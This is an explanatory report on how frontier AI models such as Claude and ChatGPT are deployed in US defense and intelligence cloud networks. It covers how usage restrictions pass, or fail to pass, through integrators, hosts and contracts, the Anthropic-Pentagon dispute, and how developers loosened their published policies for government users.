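# Usage restrictions on frontier AI models in US defense and intelligence cloud deployments

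## How commercial AI models reach military and intelligence users

Since 2024, American military and intelligence agencies have used commercial AI models from the same families as the public chatbots Claude (Anthropic), ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). These are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code or, when given tools, carry out tasks on their own. Companies that train the most capable models are usually called frontier developers. A developer typically publishes a usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with its model.

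Government users often get a commercial AI model through other companies, which build it into their own software and run it in their own data centers. The developer may be unable to see into the network where the model runs, and each contract between the developer and the user can change the developer's published usage limits. How many of those limits still apply to the government user was a question for specialists until February 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has called itself the "Department of War" since September 2025) broke publicly with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not give up two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

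### Four parties to one deployment

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, a data analysis company with large defense contracts, announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models on Amazon Web Services (AWS). TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024) reproduces their press release, and the division of labor it describes is still the clearest public example of how such a deployment works.

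Anthropic, the developer, supplied the trained model, Claude. AWS, the cloud host, supplied computing and SageMaker, a managed service on which customers run machine learning models. Palantir was the integrator, the contractor that builds a developer's model into software for an agency. It supplied its AI Platform, the application in which officials work, and held the accredited environment in which Claude ran. The agency, the fourth party, brings the data, users and task, and decides whether the model may run on its systems.

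An analyst reviewing intelligence reports works in Palantir's application rather than in Claude directly. The application sends the analyst's request and the relevant material to the copy of Claude in the cloud, then displays the answer. The companies said that this would help agencies process large volumes of data, find patterns, review documents and make decisions under time pressure. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people at Palantir as saying that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customized application.

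The developer has an even smaller role in running the system. Anthropic later sued the government, and Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On Pentagon systems, she found, Anthropic's role ends with providing the model, either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Anthropic can change the model only by training a new one that replaces it completely. Each time, the cloud providers and the Pentagon run their own security tests and evaluations before the Pentagon approves the new model for operational use. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this testing, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

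### Accreditation and the closed networks

The Pentagon assigns cloud environments Impact Levels (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL4 and IL5 are for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive and not public but not legally classified. IL6 is one step below Top Secret, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024). In 2026 the Pentagon also used the label IL7, but little public information about it is available. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes it only as supporting "highly restricted data".

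The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency reviews the security of each environment and accredits it at a particular level. In 2024, Palantir and AWS were among a limited number of companies with IL6 accreditation. Anthropic therefore began classified work in an environment for which its partners already had accreditation.

According to the same court order, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorized Anthropic's model, Claude, in June 2025 for IL4 and IL5 work and at the "High" level of FedRAMP. FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program) is the government-wide program for approving cloud services, and it is designed to let one agency reuse another's security review. These authorizations are the highest for unclassified information. To support classified projects directly, Anthropic also needed a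 Top Secret facility clearance, which the order says the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted after 18 months of vetting.

IL6 accreditation and facility clearance concern whether an outsider could get at the data and whether the supplier is fit to hold secrets. An IL6 accreditation does not determine what an official may ask the model to do. When the Pentagon gave Anthropic its facility clearance, the company's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated those restrictions as a security risk before the dispute.

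Classified work takes place on separate networks, mainly SIPRNet for Secret material and JWICS for Top Secret. Both use dedicated terminals in controlled rooms and strong encryption between sites, and neither has an ordinary connection to the public internet. Cleared staff carry data in and out through guarded transfer points. An ordinary commercial customer sends each question over the internet to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the developer can often monitor for abuse and install a newer model overnight. A classified network has no such connection, so someone has to bring in a copy of the model, and every later version, through the same transfer points.

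### Through an integrator

The best-known system on this route is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which runs on Amazon's cloud. A retired Air Force general told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops. Claude was deeply integrated into the system. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other national security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion.

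Integrators design screens, prompts and workflows around a particular model's behavior, which makes the model hard to remove. When the government ordered an end to the use of Claude, Palantir faced the prospect of replacing the model and rebuilding parts of its software, according to a source in The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). In March, nobody could say how long that would take. It took less than six months by the account of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On September 10 he told reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that about 90% of classified work overall had left Claude (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Michael had led the talks with Anthropic and had an incentive to describe a smooth exit.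 Still, his own figure put the Pentagon behind schedule, because its chief information officer had ordered Claude off all systems within 180 days of March 5, or by September 1.

Lin noted that defense contractors sell the government both products that integrate Claude and products that they only used Claude to help create. Software of the second kind may not contain a copy of Claude, which makes this use of the model harder to see.

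### Through a cloud host's model service

An agency can also use a large cloud host instead of an integrator. These hosts offer models from several developers, and a customer with an account can connect its own software to any of the models. The agency's engineers, or a contractor's, then do the work that Palantir does in the first route. The agency usually has a computing contract already, so adding a model is a small purchase.

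Little is public about the use of Claude through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud. Albergotti reported in February 2026 that Claude was available for classified use there as well as through Palantir, but did not say which agencies used it on Amazon's cloud or for what. The court record is no more specific. It shows that the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through "partner platforms" since March 2025. For a time, these two routes gave Anthropic a large lead over other AI developers. Fortune (2026) described Claude as until recently the only model authorized in classified settings, and Michael has said that the Pentagon was "solely reliant on one model". Albergotti called it "one of the few", which is probably the safer description because agencies disclose so little.

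### By direct contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department. OpenAI, Google and xAI received awards with the same ceiling that year.

A direct contract makes the agency and the developer parties to the same document, which affects who is bound by the usage terms, but it may not change where the model runs. Months after the July agreement, when Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude in an active military operation, he cited the terms of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor".

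The most visible product of direct dealing is GenAI.mil, a web portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for some 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would follow, but staff could not use it until August 31, after what Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) called months of security testing. Grok became available the same day. All three models are cleared for IL5, so the portal handles sensitive material but nothing classified. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT is used there for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

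Use of generative AI in the department has grown fast. James Mazol, a senior official, said in September that about 80,000 people there used it when the second Trump administration began, and that 1.7 million had since used GenAI.mil, around half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher number from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two figures cannot both be right as they stand, since a weekly count should not exceed the total, but either would be more than half the workforce.

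GenAI.mil users mostly have a chat window. One official complained to Vincent that other software cannot call the platform's models, that the platform cannot reach an email inbox, and that users cannot build agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The last complaint appears to conflict with the Pentagon's claim in April that staff had created 100,000 agents on the platform. Maven has far fewer users, but its model is connected to live intelligence.

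The conflict began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic started discussing putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked for an all-lawful-uses term, a clause that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. The clause hardly matters for unclassified work, where a source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) expected people to make their slides a little faster, not develop autonomous weapons. On classified networks, the clause covers a much wider range of uses.

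The Pentagon has since taken the direct approach there too. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, AWS, Reflection and, slightly later, Oracle. The list includes developers, cloud hosts and a chipmaker. Google is both a developer and a host, so one company can fill more than one of the four roles. The announcement did not mean immediate access. In September Mazol still said the department was "going to" bring frontier models to the Secret and Top Secret networks, although Michael said that Maven users were by then already trying ChatGPT and Grok.

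### Timeline

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. This formal finding lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic challenged one designation in a California district court and won, but lost its challenge to the other in the federal appeals court in Washington. Both rulings are in the list below.

- 2024: US intelligence and defense agencies begin to use Claude; the Palantir and AWS arrangement becomes public on November 7.
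- March 2025: The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov through partner platforms.
- July 2025: Anthropic signs its agreement with the Pentagon for up to $200 million.
- December 2025: GenAI.mil opens with Gemini.
- January 9, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- February 27, 2026: President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out, and Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation.
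- February 27, 2026, hours later: OpenAI announces an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon.
- March 4, 2026: Anthropic receives formal notice of its designation.
- April 2026: News reports describe the National Security Agency, a part of the Pentagon, deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos.
- May 2026: The Pentagon announces its agreements with eight companies for classified networks.
- August 27, 2026: The California court rules that the government's measures against Anthropic were illegal.
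- August 31, 2026: ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil.
- September 25, 2026: The Washington appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one, as reported in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- October 5, 2026: BBC News reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's tools.
- October 13, 2026: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
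- November 20, 2026: The request is still pending; Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely.

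## Whom a usage policy binds when a model is resold

A usage policy binds only the people and companies that have agreed to it. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy covering Claude's military use as "a purely contractual limit" in an August 2026 order. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed that April with the appeals court in Washington, had already called the policy "just a contractual limitation". Anthropic had a reason to play down the policy, since the Pentagon was accusing the company of wanting a veto over military operations. But in the California case, the government did not dispute that the limit was contractual.

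Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans is a term in a usage policy, so it binds whoever accepted the policy, and normally only Anthropic can complain of a breach. If Congress passed the same ban as a statute, it would bind every agency, including those that had never bought anything from Anthropic, and courts could enforce it. However, Anthropic can forbid things that the law allows, which is what the Pentagon objected to.

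A technical block restricts users whether or not they have agreed to it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin attributed the refusals to the choice of model, since the agency did not have Claude Gov. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to get the model to do the job. The usage policy cannot itself block a response. If an official asks Claude for something the policy forbids and the model answers, any dispute about the breach comes after the official already has the answer.

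Public promises bind customers even less. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. His statement was about what Anthropic would refuse to sign, and it did not change the obligations of agencies already running Claude.

### How a restriction travels from developer to agency

Anthropic's lawyers wrote that the company has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. For a model that reaches an agency through Palantir, a restriction has to pass through at least two contracts and one set of internal rules:

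1. Anthropic licenses Claude to the integrator or cloud host, which agrees to the usage policy. For Pentagon work, Anthropic attached a government-specific addendum.
2. The integrator sells its software to the agency under a separate contract. American contract law ordinarily binds only the parties to a contract (lawyers call this privity), so the integrator's promise to Anthropic does not bind the agency. The integrator has to get a matching promise, for example by copying the restriction into its own contract. Contract lawyers call this a flow-down clause.
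3. The agency turns its promise into instructions for the people who use the software.

The restriction can be lost at any of these steps. An integrator that wants the sale may leave it out or replace a specific ban with a general duty to obey the law. A cloud host may sell the model under its own policy, which is how Microsoft has described its sales of OpenAI's models. An agency's lawyers may accept the restriction without telling the analysts about it. If a contractor uses Claude only to help create software that it then sells to the Pentagon, Anthropic's policy covers the contractor's use of the model but may not apply to the finished product.

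A usage policy is also harder to enforce through a chain of contracts because it starts with a supplier at the far end, and each buyer along the way can refuse it. Most flow-down clauses in defense work start with the government, which can insist on them because it is paying. On March 5, 2026, for example, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered that the ban on Anthropic's products be written "into all current and future contracts", and contractors had to accept it to keep their work.

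Hegseth's January 2026 order on "any lawful use" language made refusal the department's policy. On its face, the order covers contracts with integrators and hosts as well as with developers. In the GenAI.mil talks, the Pentagon likewise asked Anthropic to let the department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes.

### What the "platform partners" agreed to

Lin's narrowly worded finding was that "DoW platform partners" had agreed to the policy as of January 2026. She did not name them, though Palantir and AWS were the partners in the arrangement announced in 2024. On that finding, Anthropic could hold its partners to the policy by complaining to them, refusing them the next model, ending the license or suing. Anthropic had a contract claim against the Pentagon only if a partner had passed the restriction on or the Pentagon had accepted it directly.

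Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon "had previously accepted" the two restrictions, but this is less clear than Anthropic made it sound. Its main support was that the Pentagon, to Anthropic's knowledge, "did not object" to them when it began using Claude Gov, which is weaker evidence of acceptance than a signed agreement. The July 2025 agreement was a direct contract and, given Anthropic's stated practice, presumably included a usage policy, but neither Lin nor Anthropic's lawyers quoted its terms.

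The Pentagon also seems to have treated the policy as a description of what it could do with Claude. When Michael cited the terms of Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor, he argued that they "clearly permitted" the military use that Anthropic had questioned. He would be unlikely to argue that the Pentagon had kept to those terms if he thought they didn't apply to it.

A subcontractor ordinarily needs the prime contractor to bring a contract claim against the federal government, so Anthropic might not have been able to sue the department itself. If the prime contractor was Palantir, it would have had to press a supplier's claim against one of its own most valuable customers, over a use that the customer wanted.

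The resale chain also complicates exceptions, because Anthropic's partners could not waive Anthropic's restrictions and only Anthropic could grant an exception. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Michael described this as an "approval role" in operational decisions, and Anthropic denied ever asking for one. Both may have been sincere, since a commander in the middle of an operation would see such a call as much like asking for permission, even if Anthropic had not sought that role.

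### One request on a Secret network

Suppose an analyst at a Pentagon agency, working in Palantir's platform at IL6 in January 2026, loads a large set of location records from Americans' phones and asks for the home address and daily movements of everyone who attended a series of protests. Suppose also that this falls under Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance, but the agency's lawyers consider it legal. The contracts are not public, so some entries below are inferences from the court record and from the division of labor the companies announced.

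| Party | What it agreed to | Would it notice the breach? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The agency's rules for its systems, probably not Anthropic's policy itself | Only if someone had explained the restriction | Drop the request or report it |
| Agency | Its contract with Palantir, including Anthropic's limits only if Palantir passed them on | Yes, if supervisors or auditors read the logs and know the limits | Stop the work, discipline staff, change its rules |
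| Palantir | Anthropic's usage policy and its own contract with the agency | Perhaps, if its staff support the system and can see requests | Object, restrict the function, or tell Anthropic as far as secrecy rules allow |
| AWS | Its agreements with Anthropic and Palantir, which may include the policy | Unlikely, since it supplies computing and not the application | Suspend the service, in principle |
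| Anthropic | Its license with its partners | No, because it cannot see the prompts | Complain to its partners, withhold the next model, end the license or sue, but not shut off the running copy |

The agency and Palantir are best placed to notice a breach of the usage policy, but they have the least reason to complain, because the agency wants the model's answer and Palantir wants to keep the contract. Anthropic cares most about the restriction, but it would have to hear of the breach from someone who has a clearance and is willing to discuss classified work.

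According to Michael's court declaration, the questioning he complained of was a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that sells the Pentagon operational support software. Lin found nothing in the administrative record to show whether the concern was about Claude's abilities, law or morality, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk, calling it a sign of the company's "hostile posture". Developers that cannot see into the network have almost no way to check compliance except by asking the integrator, and some may decide not to ask after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

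The agency can also act against the developer through the contractor. Anthropic itself pointed out that procurement rules let an agency direct changes to a contractor's subcontracting arrangements or negotiate a subcontractor's removal. The Pentagon could use these rules to remove Claude while keeping Palantir.

### OpenAI's models under Microsoft's terms

Microsoft offered OpenAI's models to the Pentagon while OpenAI's policy banned military use. In June 2023, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that customers of Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud service for public agencies, could now use GPT-4 and GPT-3. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon office that collects and shares military research, confirmed that the center would experiment with the models. OpenAI's published policy listed "military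 and warfare" among its forbidden uses until January 10, 2024, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

This is evidence only that tests were planned, and the plan may not have broken the policy. OpenAI's ban covered "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave military use as an example. A research office trying out a language model on its documents creates little such risk. The Intercept read the wording more broadly, as apparently ruling out any official use by the Defense Department.

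At an October 2023 training seminar for Pentagon staff, a Microsoft employee suggested, among other things, using OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to create pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a fight and coordinate fire. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) publicized the slides. Microsoft said it had suggested the idea but had not begun the work. OpenAI said it had taken no part in the presentation and that its policies prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or injure people.

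Microsoft also told The Intercept that if the Pentagon used any OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's usage policies would govern. If so, Microsoft was selling under its own rules, and its failure to pass along OpenAI's ban was not just an oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson, however, spoke as though OpenAI's prohibitions still covered the tools. The agreement between the two companies might settle the matter, perhaps because Microsoft had promised to impose similar limits, but neither company pointed to such a clause.

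The question came up again when US Africa Command bought Azure services in September 2024. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) quoted the procurement document, which listed "OpenAI tools" among the features essential to the command's mission. The purchase, worth less than $15 million, was made through Microsoft's share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract. By then OpenAI had dropped its general military ban but still prohibited weapons use. Asked about the purchase, OpenAI said that it "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command" and referred questions to Microsoft. That was probably accurate, and it meant that OpenAI had no contract with the user, even though its policy was the one in question. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure OpenAI Service had authorization for IL6, which opened the same route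 to Secret systems.

### Israel's military and the Azure cutoff

The best-documented case of a cloud host enforcing its terms against a military concerns Israel. It began with an Associated Press investigation of internal company data and documents, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), which found that the Israeli military was buying OpenAI's models through Azure. In March 2024, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was nearly 200 times higher than just before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

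That figure measures how much the military used the technology but not what it was used for, and the data did not show which OpenAI models were involved. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and search intercepted communications, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. OpenAI's policy at the time told customers not to use its products to harm people. It is unclear whether that prohibited translating a phone call if the translation later helped someone choose a target. OpenAI told the reporters that it had no partnership with Israel's military.

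Microsoft responded three months later with its own review. Microsoft (2025) wrote in May that the Israeli defense ministry had to follow Microsoft's terms of service, Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct. The statement did not mention OpenAI or its policy. Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in government clouds supplied by other companies.

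On August 6, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft said its standard terms prohibited this and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft told its employees that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to an unnamed unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, identified it as Unit 8200, the military's elite surveillance agency. Their sources said Microsoft had told Israeli officials that the unit had violated the company's terms by storing the calls in Azure.

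A host can turn off a service that it runs itself, but Anthropic cannot do this on the Pentagon's systems. The practical effect of Microsoft's cutoff on Unit 8200 is doubtful, though. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials told local newspapers the unit had backed up its data before losing access. An Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek added that the Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft would not explain how it would prevent the unit's work from moving to one of them.

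Microsoft's first review cleared the ministry, and the company reopened the question only because journalists had inside sources, not because its own monitoring had found the breach. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that when Microsoft completed the inquiry in June 2026, it announced tighter human rights controls for its work with national security agencies. The measures include stricter reviews before it signs such deals. But The Decoder noted that the investigators had never examined the contents of the military's data. They established that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services, and had to rely on other evidence for what it stored there.

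Usage rules would be harder to enforce against an American agency on a Secret network. Leaking details of its work to a newspaper can be a crime, so the kind of report that prompted Microsoft to act is less likely to appear. The American government can also retaliate against an American company more severely than Israel's can. In the Israeli case, Microsoft enforced its own rules. OpenAI had no visible part in the decision, although the Israeli military had been buying its models.

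### When the host has promised any lawful use

The cloud hosts Microsoft, AWS and Google are among the companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply classified networks for "lawful operational use". If one of them resells a model whose developer forbids a lawful use, it has made conflicting promises.

A company ordinarily cannot pass on more rights than it has received. If Amazon holds Claude on the condition that customers do not use it for mass surveillance, promising the Pentagon every lawful use does not remove that condition. When the Pentagon asks for a use that is lawful but forbidden, Amazon can either refuse, breaking its promise to the Pentagon, or allow it, breaking its agreement with Anthropic. A careful host would try to avoid this choice in advance by exempting other companies' models from its agreement with the Pentagon, persuading the developer to loosen its terms, or no longer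 offering the model. Little is public about whether any host has negotiated such an exemption. The conflict has not been tested with Claude, because by May the Pentagon was already removing it.

If the host sided with the Pentagon, the developer could sue the host, but it would have strong reasons not to, because the host may be both a major shareholder and a seller of its models. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 filing that Google and Amazon Web Services each owned at least 10% of its stock, and Microsoft has been OpenAI's largest investor.

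The host's own rules have the same problem. Microsoft said its terms prohibit use of its services "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Taken literally, that would rule out support for a lawful airstrike. A host that promises the military every lawful use must either read such a rule very loosely or waive it for them. Microsoft may therefore be unable to enforce the rule it applied to Unit 8200 against the Pentagon, at least where the surveillance is legal under American law.

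The Pentagon's simplest solution is to have the developer sign the same clause as the host. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that when OpenAI negotiated to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, accepting "all lawful uses" meant giving up any restrictions of its own, whether for moral or technical reasons. A host that resells the model then has no stricter developer policy to pass on.

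Outsiders struggle to find out what even a single direct contract contains. The Intercept (2026) sued for documents on OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon and received one in which the department sought a version of the technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and the final agreement omits the language. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and the Pentagon had marked none of those it released as a draft. When an agency gets a model through a host rather than directly from the developer, outsiders would need the final text of both agreements, and to know which one prevails when they differ, to work out which limits apply.

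## How developers loosened their published rules for governments

An agency may be working under looser rules than the published ones, even when every reseller passes on the developer's rules faithfully, because the developer has relaxed them. Developers have done this in three ways. Some leave the public policy alone and grant a chosen customer an exception by contract. Some rewrite the public policy, which relaxes the rule for everyone. Some write a separate policy for government work, which makes the public policy a poor guide to what an agency may do.

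If a developer rewrites its public policy, anyone can compare the old page with the new one. With an exception, outsiders can read the ban but have to rely on the developer to say who is exempt and from what. A separate policy may be entirely private. Exceptions and separate policies can be hard to tell apart, and Anthropic's Pentagon terms were formally an addendum to its ordinary policy. In practice, an arrangement works as an exception if a reader can determine what an agency may do from the public policy and a short published list of exemptions. This was roughly possible for Anthropic's government customers in 2024 but no longer possible by January 2026.

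### Anthropic's exceptions of June 2024

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6, ruled out a lot of ordinary intelligence work. It banned tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and gave facial recognition and "battlefield management applications" as examples. It also banned breaking into computer systems, designing or producing weapons, spreading misleading information about people or groups, and identifying content for a government to censor. An analyst who used Claude to follow a foreign officer's movements through intercepted messages would have broken the tracking rule.

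A clause in the same policy let Anthropic tailor these restrictions by contract to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining restrictions and safeguards were enough to limit the harm. The company had summarized the new policy a month earlier in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), which covers elections, products for minors, biometric data and the countries whose police could use Claude for office work, but not the clause on governments.

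Anthropic publicized its first use of the clause in June 2024, when it announced that it had written "a set of contractual exceptions" allowing carefully selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations, and the exceptions applied only to models in one of its lower risk categories.

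A help page, Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, adds domestic surveillance to the bans that stayed and gives five considerations for deciding which agencies qualify:

- how suitable the model is for the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under

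These considerations are sensible, but Anthropic did not say how it weighs them, whether an agency that does badly on one can still qualify, or which agencies it had selected. The third is also hard to apply to classified work, because an agency may be willing to talk but legally unable to describe what it is doing.

### From exceptions to a Pentagon policy

The next loosening became public only through litigation. In her August 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin described a "DoW-specific usage policy" with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. As of January 2026, the DoW policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection", but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

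Collection goes well beyond analyzing material that an agency already holds, because it means acquiring more, for instance by intercepting communications. Lin did not say which kinds of collection the policy allowed or when Anthropic agreed to them.

When the Pentagon then asked for a contract without usage restrictions, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop two. The January policy must therefore have contained restrictions beyond those two, but they have not been made public. The table sets out the stages. Its last column is partly inferred, because the drafts Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged are not fully public and Lin described only their outline.

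| Use | Public policy, June 2024 | Government exceptions, June 2024 | Pentagon policy, January 2026 | Anthropic's offer in the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Barred where it meant tracking people without consent | Permitted for selected agencies | Permitted | Permitted |
| Intelligence collection | Largely barred by the privacy and tracking rules | Not mentioned, so presumably still barred | "Certain" collection permitted; which kinds is not public | Permitted, short of mass surveillance of Americans |
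| Offensive cyber operations | Barred | Barred if "malicious" | Permitted | Permitted |
| Disinformation campaigns | Barred | Barred | Not public | No separate ban |
| Censorship for a government | Barred | Barred | Not public | No separate ban |
| Weapons | Design and production barred | Design and use barred | Lethal autonomous warfare barred; the rest is not public | Only lethal autonomous warfare barred |
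| Surveillance of Americans | Tracking without consent barred | Domestic surveillance barred | Mass surveillance barred; the rest is not public | Only mass surveillance barred |

In the last two rows, the bans themselves become narrower. A ban on "the design or use of weapons" covers a guided missile that a soldier aims and fires, but a ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not. "Domestic surveillance" could include an agency watching a single American, which "mass surveillance" would not. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that these two uses had "never been included" in Anthropic's contracts with the department. Lin's findings support that statement, but it could be true even if Anthropic had dropped every other ban in the table.

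Anthropic's use of the word "exceptions" also changed. In 2024 it referred to a few uses that Anthropic permitted despite a general ban. In Amodei's February 2026 statement, "these two exceptions" are uses that Anthropic would still forbid under a general permission. A week or so later, Anthropic used the word the same way when it said that its "only concerns" had been its exceptions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

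Amodei's statement also said that national security agencies were already using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. Neither is on the June 2024 list of permitted uses. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". This was the clearest sign of how far practice had moved from the published rules. If the report is right, either the policy covering the Pentagon allowed Claude to help people choose targets or the Pentagon broke that policy. The first seems more likely, because Anthropic was by then saying publicly that it had no concerns beyond the two it had raised.

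While Anthropic was relaxing its rules for the Pentagon, it was tightening some of the same rules for everyone else. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section against compromising computers and networks, effective that September, in response to misuse the company had seen. No more than four months later, the Pentagon's version permitted offensive cyber operations. The two policies need not conflict, because governments have legal authority that private hackers lack, and an intelligence agency breaking into a foreign military network is a different kind of user from a ransomware gang. But someone reading the public announcement in 2025 had no way to learn that the rule had, or would soon have, an important exemption.

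The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, has more detailed bans than earlier versions. Its weapons section now names software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". The policy describes its main prohibitions as applying "to all users and use cases", and a few paragraphs later it repeats the 2024 clause on government contracts nearly word for word.

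### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

OpenAI instead changed its public policy page, removing "military and warfare" from the list of forbidden uses on January 10, 2024, as part of a larger rewrite. It did not announce the removal. The company now told users not to "harm yourself or others" and kept only the weapons example, which it expanded from developing weapons to developing or using them.

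The Intercept noticed the deletion two days later and asked OpenAI about it. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, first explained that the company wanted universal principles that are easy to remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others." Felix would not say whether that rule covered all military use, but said OpenAI still prohibited everyone, including armed forces, from using its technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property, or engage in unauthorized activity that breaches the security of a system.

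Within days, OpenAI gave Army Technology a second explanation. A spokesperson said that some national security uses fit the company's mission, and that it was "already working with DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open source software. The spokesperson said it had been unclear whether the old word "military" allowed such work. This is a better explanation than readability, since removing three words does not make a page much easier to read. It also means that OpenAI had started a project with DARPA before deciding whether its own policy permitted it.

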